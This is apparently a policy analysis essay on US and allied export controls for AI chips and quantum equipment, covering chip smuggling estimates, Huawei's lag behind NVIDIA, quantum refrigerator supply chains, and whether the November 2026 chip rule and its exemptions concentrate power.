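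Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adds an allowance for undetected cases. It gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

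The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Two cases account for almost 90% of the known chips in the first method. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics give some independent support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

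### What Huawei can make

According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of NVIDIA's output. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of NVIDIA's B300 and half that of the H100 from 2022. With a quarter as many chips, each with a seventh of the power, Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's compute.

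Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind NVIDIA until 2030, mainly because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for NVIDIA. Huawei plans to compensate with bigger chips, systems that link 8,192 of them, and chips stacked in layers, but the stacked chips won't reach its AI products until 2030. Memory is also a constraint, and Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of NVIDIA's by 2028.

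This is some of the best evidence that controls work, because it links a specific machine that China can't buy to shortcomings in Chinese chips. It supports controls on chip-making tools more than controls on finished chips.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much capacity, according to Epoch AI's late-November figure.

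### Are controls the cause?

Chinese companies could have less compute than American ones for reasons other than export controls. American companies began buying AI chips in large numbers earlier and have more money to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimate, so money alone could explain a large gap. But a company short of chips can't serve many customers, so their low revenue may be partly a result of the controls.

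Software also affects how well Chinese chips compete. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

If a lack of money or a late start were the main reason China lags in AI chips, it should lag about as much in data-centre buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has about 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about 14% as much AI compute. This suggests that neither is the main problem, but the evidence is not conclusive. Many of the buildings are used for ordinary computing, and chips are the most expensive part of an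 AI data centre, so a lack of money could limit chips more than buildings.

Black-market prices are stronger evidence. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Buyers who pay that much can't get enough of the chips they want legally. For them, the controls work like a tax of 50% to 100%, which is a heavy burden but much less restrictive than a ban.

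### The much smaller gap in models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match scores that proprietary models reached earlier. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Other estimates are longer. Mozilla found a gap of about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months.

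Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that benchmarks are products of their era, so it is a mistake to compare models from several years on a single set. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that laboratories keep for their own use.

Hardware alone would predict a longer lag. Going by Epoch AI's shares, the United States has about 7.2 times as much compute as China. If American compute has grown at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, China now has as much as the United States had

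ln 7.2 / ln 3.3 ≈ 1.65 years ago, or about 20 months.

Chinese developers make up most of that difference, perhaps by writing more efficient software, devoting more of their chips to a few training runs, or training their models on the answers of better ones, which is called distillation. Ahmed's article attributes China's recent difficulties to export controls, a crackdown on distillation and Chinese chips that are still maturing, so a nine-month gap can't be attributed to the controls alone.

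Access to chips is clearly not the only thing that holds developers back. Raschka also lists Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon that was 177 days behind even though no export rule limits Amazon's purchases at home. But Chinese developers haven't managed without American chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that only two of the Chinese-developed models in its sample used Chinese chips for training. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that NVIDIA still led in frontier training in July 2026.

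Export controls may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit how good its best model is, because serving customers and running AI agents takes computing power long after training ends.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

Chip designers have repeatedly worked around the American thresholds. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the first gap in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, under 2% of the H800s China had bought legally.

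Even a threshold with no gaps loses force as algorithms improve. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre just below the limit can perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, which is close to published estimates for language models. After *n* years, those 90 days would be worth

4.7 × 10^24 × 3^*n* operations by today's methods.

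That is 1.4 × 10^25 after one year, 4.2 × 10^25 after two and 1.3 × 10^26 after three. In under three years, a rental that needs no licence could produce a model as good as one that takes 10^26 operations today.

Better chips also lower the cost. CNAS (2023) reported that the performance per dollar of high-end AI chips was doubling roughly every two years. Combined with the assumed ninefold gain from better algorithms, this would cut the cost of the same result by a factor of 18 after two years, so a $100 million training run would cost about $5.6 million.

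How much this erosion matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If a government wants to keep a rival from gaining a particular dangerous ability, a fixed threshold will eventually fail. If it wants to stay ahead, the erosion is less serious, because the leader can use the same algorithms on more and better chips. CNAS expected a fixed threshold to widen the gap between the chips available inside and outside China. BIS could update its thresholds every year, but that would make planning difficult for companies that design factories and data centres years ahead.

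### Did the quantum controls reach a bottleneck?

Superconducting quantum computers need dilution refrigerators, which use a mixture of two forms of helium to cool a chip almost to absolute zero. Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, consider these refrigerators one of the best targets for export controls. *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, The Quantum Insider's account of their analysis, reports that only a few companies make them on an industrial scale, led by Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain.

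Controls on that bottleneck were incomplete at first. After Britain refused a licence for Oxford Instruments equipment, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences was reportedly able to buy refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors because Finland had not yet fully introduced its own controls. The EU's common rules have since made such purchases harder.

By then Chinese companies were making their own refrigerators. QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui began factory production within two years of the first controls, according to Cho and Shagina. According to a summary on the website quantum.security, China had ten or more manufacturers by 2026, up from none. One of them, CSSC Pengli, has been on the US Entity List since 2023. Its founder, Chen Jie, called the list an "Honor Roll", because domestic orders surged once Chinese laboratories could no longer buy American equipment.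 The controls have clearly not left China without refrigerators, though the number of manufacturers doesn't show whether their products match those from Bluefors in cooling power, price or reliability.

Lasers, optical parts and control electronics have always been a weaker bottleneck, because more companies make them. Cho and Shagina think controls on these goods raise costs and slow purchases but don't permanently stop a buyer. Enriched silicon is scarce, but Russia and China can produce some themselves. Neutral-atom computers, which have some of the lowest estimates of the qubits needed for code-breaking, don't need a dilution refrigerator, so even a perfect embargo on refrigerators wouldn't block that design.

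Chinese quantum computers have kept improving. In December 2024, China Telecom presented the 504-qubit Tianyan-504, whose chip was intended partly to test Chinese control electronics. The same month, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China described Zuchongzhi 3.0, which has 105 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of about 0.38%. Google's Willow has the same number of qubits and only a slightly lower error rate. A year later, the university's team showed that its error correction improved as the code grew, as Willow's had in 2024.

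Despite these results, it is too early to know whether the quantum controls have slowed China's progress. The American list was three months old when Zuchongzhi 3.0 appeared, and a laboratory can use a good refrigerator for many years. A shortage would show up later, when someone needs dozens of large refrigerators for a machine with many thousands of qubits.

### From denial to industrial policy

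Cho and Shagina conclude that Western governments now use export controls to shape their own quantum industries as well as to deny technology to rivals, an approach they call "anticipatory containment". Governments usually control mature products first and then work back to the parts and materials. In quantum computing, they have restricted almost the whole supply chain before the industry sells much, while investing public money in the companies that supply it. The American government plans to invest $2 billion in nine companies, and Britain has committed £2.5 billion to its quantum strategy.

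Each of the two policies depends on the other. A bottleneck is useful only while the company that holds it stays in business, and an export ban takes away some of that company's customers. If Bluefors lost enough sales, a government might have to replace the income to keep a Chinese competitor from overtaking it. Cho and Shagina also recommend screening foreign investment so that a rival can't buy the supplier.

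Their argument is convincing, but it makes the controls harder to evaluate. A flourishing Chinese refrigerator industry counts as a failure if the aim is to delay China, but a government could call the same policy a success if it wanted a strong Western industry.

Western countries also depend on each other and on China. Soderling, in *Dual-Use Supply Chains and the New Geopolitics of Control*, notes that the United States relies heavily on European cryogenics. CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) describes persistent gaps in American supply chains and a reliance on foreign suppliers such as China. China restricts exports of its technology for cooling to within 6 degrees of absolute zero. In *Quantum Computing's Industrial Challenge* (2026), CNAS warns the United States and Europe against pursuing self-reliance to the point where each pays to duplicate what the other already makes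 well.

### Lost sales and slower research

NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's note that cites the same market research, puts NVIDIA's shipments at 678,000 chips, 44% (about 530,000) fewer than a year earlier. At the roughly $12,000 Chinese buyers had paid for each H20, the lost sales would come to about $6.4 billion in half a year.

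American controls account for only part of that loss. Epoch AI points out that China itself restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed sales to resume. NVIDIA can also sell much of what it would have made for China to other customers, who currently want more chips than they can get. The larger loss may come later, if Huawei uses its guaranteed home market to become a serious competitor abroad.

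Quantum suppliers are much smaller, so a few lost customers or a slow licence can hurt them more. In the Netherlands, Quantum Delta NL, the national quantum programme, developed a shared export-control service with a specialist company to save start-ups time and money. Such a service is helpful, but the need for it shows that small companies struggle to handle the rules alone.

Universities also have to work out how export rules apply to them. Chicago Quantum Exchange's *The Quantum Law Navigator* (2026) warns that layers of law can impede access to foreign talent, equipment and public funding. *The Border Around Quantum* gives the example of a physicist who must check export rules before sending a chip design to a colleague overseas. Each check may be quick, but researchers who are unsure of the rules may decide not to collaborate at all, and statistics don't count the projects they never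 start.

In an October 2026 paper, the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC) asked for faster licensing and for the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a standing authorisation that lets exporters ship most listed items to a few friendly countries without applying each time. But *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licensing takes.

That is a serious omission, because the cost depends on the length of the delay. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months would use up more than a fifth of it while waiting four months for a licence, but could easily manage a two-week wait. QuIC could ask its members when they applied and when they got an answer. The request about South Korea is easier to support without such figures, since delaying sales to a friendly country does little to slow China.

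### Is a temporary delay worth it?

A temporary delay is most valuable when the defender needs only a limited time to prepare. Quantum controls fit this case because defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography. Once hospitals and ministries have replaced their old encryption, it would matter much less if China became fully self-sufficient in quantum computing.

AI has no similar finishing line, but a delay could still matter if AI begins to do most AI research and small leads start to grow. Total compute limits how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, and the American advantage in it is already about sevenfold. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued in 2025 that American dominance in AI depends on keeping this advantage. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the controls still holding when AI takes over most of the research, and on the United States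 using its lead well.

The best argument against controls is that they give Chinese suppliers the customers they used to lack. A laboratory in Hefei with a free choice would buy a refrigerator from Bluefors, because a broken cooler can delay work by months. If controls prevent that, it has to test a local model, report the faults and buy the improved version. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued in 2025 that controls had persuaded leading Chinese laboratories to support localisation in this way, and it expects Chinese suppliers eventually to export to Europe. The West would then have lost both the sales and the leverage, and lifting the controls wouldn't bring either back. *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (Huber, 2024) had already called the controls "neither effective nor desirable".

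RUSI also says that strong state support laid the basis for a Chinese supply chain years earlier, so controls may only have sped up a change that was already coming. Self-sufficiency also seems much easier to achieve in refrigerators than in chips. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take over most of their home market, but a company can dominate a protected market even if its chips are four years behind.

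Better data could show which effect is stronger. For AI chips, the most useful data would be how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which cloud providers could report, and how the black-market premium changes over time. If the premium and smuggling both fall, Chinese chips are probably replacing NVIDIA's. If the premium stays high, the controls are still limiting supply. It would also help to know how many leading Chinese models are trained entirely on Chinese chips.

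For quantum equipment, an independent laboratory could test Chinese and Finnish refrigerators side by side and publish their cooling power, failure rates and prices. Researchers could also compare how fast Chinese production grew after 2024 in parts that the West restricts tightly, such as large refrigerators, and parts it restricts loosely, such as many lasers. If both grew equally fast, state support was probably the main cause. If refrigerator production grew much faster, the controls probably helped China build its own industry.

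## Do access rules themselves concentrate power?

The officials who license exports of AI chips can keep them from a weapons laboratory, but they also decide which harmless companies may buy them, how long those companies wait and what they must promise. Access rules could concentrate power in four ways. The cost of complying could drive out small providers, exemptions could steer business to particular firms, governments could trade licences for unrelated concessions, and a provider or government could cut off customers who depend on it. Cases of the last two are well documented, but there is less evidence for the first two, partly because the US rule of November 2026 is less than three weeks old.

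### Compliance costs

The November rule, which includes checks on clients' owners, is 132 pages long by Johnson's count. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether those sites count as linked, and whether to run Chinese clients' work on separate machines.

Much of this work costs about the same whatever the operator's size. If lawyers, ownership databases and a compliance officer cost $500,000 a year (an assumed figure), that is 2.5% of revenue for an operator earning $20 million and 0.005% for one earning $10 billion. The smallest operators avoid some of this cost, because a stand-alone data centre with fewer than 86 Rubin GPUs can't exceed the threshold however many Chinese clients it has. Medium-sized operators therefore probably bear the heaviest burden.

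Nobody has yet published figures on what the rule costs. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support. The call suggests that companies are struggling, but it doesn't show how much they are spending.

European privacy law offers better evidence. The economist Garrett Johnson and two colleagues followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Compliance rules can therefore favour large firms, but the advantage may be temporary.

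Lenders could strengthen the effect for data centres. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cites bankers who said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by 13 November. That was three days before BIS announced the rule, so the smuggling investigations and the fear of new controls were enough to stall them. On 17 November, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

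A property consultant told Mustaffa (2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*) that projects could struggle to raise money if they rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. Amazon can pay for a data centre out of its profits, but a new company in Johor usually needs a bank loan.

### The exemption for American companies

American companies are exempt from the rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if the exporter files reports. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls the result a "two-tier operating environment", strict for local and other foreign operators and easy for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies already have 61% of the world cloud market. However, an American company still needs a licence to rent a Chinese client more computing power than the threshold allows.

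Even a short wait for a licence could be expensive. Suppose a Malaysian company and Microsoft each order 1,000 H200s for a site in Johor, and the Malaysian company's licence takes four months. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the Malaysian company misses out on

1,000 × 24 × 120 × $2.50 = $7.2 million

in rent, while Microsoft's chips are already earning. A customer who needs capacity now will go to Microsoft and may sign for several years. The real delay could be shorter or longer, since BIS has had little time to decide any applications.

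Malaysia has a lot at stake, with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements.

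On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rule. He said it had asked the United States for the names of companies importing NVIDIA's chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Licence applications and exporters' reports go to Washington, so the American government may know more about the chips in Johor than the Malaysian government does.

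Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but not on investors from China or elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said the condition was that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the rule contains no such requirement, so he may have meant something else under negotiation. On 6 December, The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had sent two ministers to meet chipmakers and that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected.

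Singapore's government defended the country's reputation, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Garekar adds that the government is exploring with American officials "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Brazil's government is assessing the rule's impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving no reason for Brazil's place on the list, and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction in the port of Pecém.

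BIS has a plausible security reason for the exemption, because American authorities can inspect and punish a company based in the United States more easily than one based in Kuala Lumpur. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor substitute for checking what it does with the hardware. Supermicro, the company at the centre of one of the largest alleged smuggling schemes, is based in California.

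### Trading licences for something else

The exemption may favour American clouds without anyone having intended it. In several other recent cases, the US government openly traded export permission for money or concessions:

- In May 2025 it began requiring licences for chip-design software sold to China, then dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade deal.
- In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for licences. American export law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, and lawyers disputed whether this was one.
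- In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, under a truce in which China eased its own controls on rare-earth minerals.

The January 2026 policy on H200s has a similar feature. Chips bound for China must pass through an American laboratory for testing, which lets the government charge a 25% import tariff on them.

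Governments can reasonably trade one export control for another. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets, and China was using its export licences for them as leverage. The revenue share is much harder to defend, because a 15% payment from NVIDIA does not reduce any threat its chips pose to national security. Such deals also give other countries reason to doubt that the next restriction is about security.

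No public evidence shows that BIS has offered any of the five countries a licence in exchange for something unrelated. But Anwar raised the chip rule with President Trump and with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade deals rather than export licences. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, so export licensing and trade negotiations are unlikely to stay separate.

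### Customers who lost access

A customer can lose a service because of a government's order, another country's sanctions or the provider's own terms:

| Customer | What it lost | Who acted | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim Khan, prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Microsoft email | The US government imposed sanctions; Microsoft disputes parts of the account | A US executive order |
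| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, July 2025 | Email and Teams, for about a week | Microsoft | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them |
| A unit of Israel's defence ministry, September 2025 | Some cloud storage and AI services | Microsoft | Terms of service that forbid mass surveillance of civilians |
| Megaspeed and six related companies, November 2026 | Potentially all data-centre services in Malaysia | Malaysian authorities, after a US listing | The US Entity List and Malaysian official advice |

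President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court's staff in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported that May that Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, had lost access to his email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

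The case of Nayara, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, shows how far sanctions can reach. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to the refiner, although neither Indian nor American law required this. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Many people would approve of Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit. Journalists had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's content, and then disabled some services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved its data. A well-funded customer with some warning can move its data in time, unlike a person who loses an email account overnight.

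The Malaysian case is the closest to AI compute. On 24 November 2026 the United States added the seven companies to the Entity List. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysian operators were then advised not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. The suspicion of smuggling is serious, but the advice followed an American listing rather than a Malaysian court ruling.

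Replacing an email service takes days, but moving to another cloud could take a large AI developer months. No well-known case of this kind has yet involved a quantum cloud.

### Draghi's warning and national computers

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned against relying on foreign clouds for access to quantum computers. Of the ten technology companies investing most in quantum, he counted five in the United States, four in China and none in the EU. He thought it was too late to build challengers to the largest American providers of ordinary cloud services, and advised Europe to keep control of security and encryption instead. The worry about dependence became much less hypothetical a few months later, when the prosecutor lost email access.

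Europe has responded with EuroHPC's quantum computers and planned AI gigafactories. South Korea also announced in October 2025 that its government and largest companies would obtain more than 260,000 NVIDIA chips, and the next month Canada budgeted about C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure.

A country that also needs American technology cannot easily choose a Chinese supplier instead. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the pressure on South-East Asian countries to align their technology with either the United States or China.

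A rough calculation shows how much national computers could spread compute between countries. The world has about 44 million H100-equivalents by Liang's figures, and Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI compute is in the United States. If ten other countries each built a site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs, they would add about 8.8 million H100-equivalents, and the American share would fall to 60%. That is a real change, but it would require a million of NVIDIA's best chips and would not last. If all other compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the ten sites' share would drop from 17% to about 6% in a year.

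A national computer could concentrate power within each country. A researcher who criticises the government can now choose among several foreign clouds. If the only affordable machine belongs to a ministry, the ministry can reject the researcher's application and claim it did so on scientific merit. Public ownership by several bodies, or by a university that is independent in practice, reduces this risk. The US government could also still restrict the next delivery of chips.

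### Six safeguards

Different safeguards work against different abuses, and some make another problem worse:

| Safeguard | Compliance costs | Favoured firms | Unrelated bargaining | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Lowers them | Makes favours visible | Helps a little | Gives customers warning |
| Appeal | Favours those with lawyers | Helps | Helps if judges are independent | Very useful if fast |
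| Equal-treatment duty | Little effect | Very useful | Helps a little | Helps |
| Approval by several parties | Raises them | Helps | Very useful if they are independent | Very useful |
| Outside audit | Raises them slightly | Very useful, but late | Helps expose it | Comes too late |
| Expiry date | Clears away old rules | Ends old favours | Can make it worse | Useful for emergency orders |

Published criteria would help Brazil most directly. If BIS stated what puts a country on the list, Brazil could fix the problem or show that it didn't exist. A precise test can encourage companies to design around it, as the 100-qubit step in the quantum rule does, but that is usually a smaller problem than having a list nobody can explain.

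Appeals are weak in American export control. A company denied a licence can appeal to a senior Commerce official, but the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. The same law let Commerce issue the November rule without first consulting the public. Nayara's quick recovery suggests that going to court can help even before a ruling.

BIS could fix the exemption for American companies by letting any operator in the five countries skip the licence if it passed the same security checks and filed the same reports. BIS set up a route for vetted foreign data centres in 2024, and Singapore's "trusted access" might lead to something similar. But vetting costs money, so small operators would still be at a disadvantage.

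Approval by several parties is only a check if they can refuse. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help Commerce review licence applications, but all four answer to the president, so they are unlikely to block a bargain the president wants. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, the Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, without needing the consent of either. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A veto for Congress or a group of allies would be a much stronger check, though it would slow urgent decisions.

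Outside auditors could settle the argument about the two-tier market by comparing how long American and foreign operators wait for chips. American law keeps individual licence applications confidential, although a 2025 law requires reports to Congress on some applications involving listed companies. A general auditor would need to see every decision. An audit can reveal favouritism, but usually after the disadvantaged company has lost its customers.

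**Expiry dates** would have removed the AI Diffusion Rule sooner. It stayed in the regulations for about eighteen months after the government disowned it. But a fixed date can become a bargaining opportunity, as the one-year suspension of the ownership rule did. Expiry dates work better for emergency orders. For example, a provider ordered to cut off a customer could restore service after two weeks unless a judge had confirmed the order.

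### Would unrestricted access spread power more widely?

Defenders of access rules point out that a market without them would also concentrate power, because the chips would go to whoever could pay most. A university can't outbid a large AI company. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, for example, could be worth more than ten times as much each year as the EU and its member states together put into EuroHPC.

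If providers did not check their customers' identities, model theft would give powerful groups a further advantage. A spy agency or a large criminal group could rent machines through front companies and use them to run stolen models. Honest small customers would gain much less, since most of them have little trouble proving who they are.

This is a good argument for having rules, and some access rules clearly do spread power. For example, EuroHPC gives researchers free computing time, and SURF plans to train beginners on its quantum computer. But the argument doesn't justify every condition a government attaches to a licence. BIS could keep all the security checks in its five-country rule and still offer a Malaysian operator the same exemption as Microsoft.
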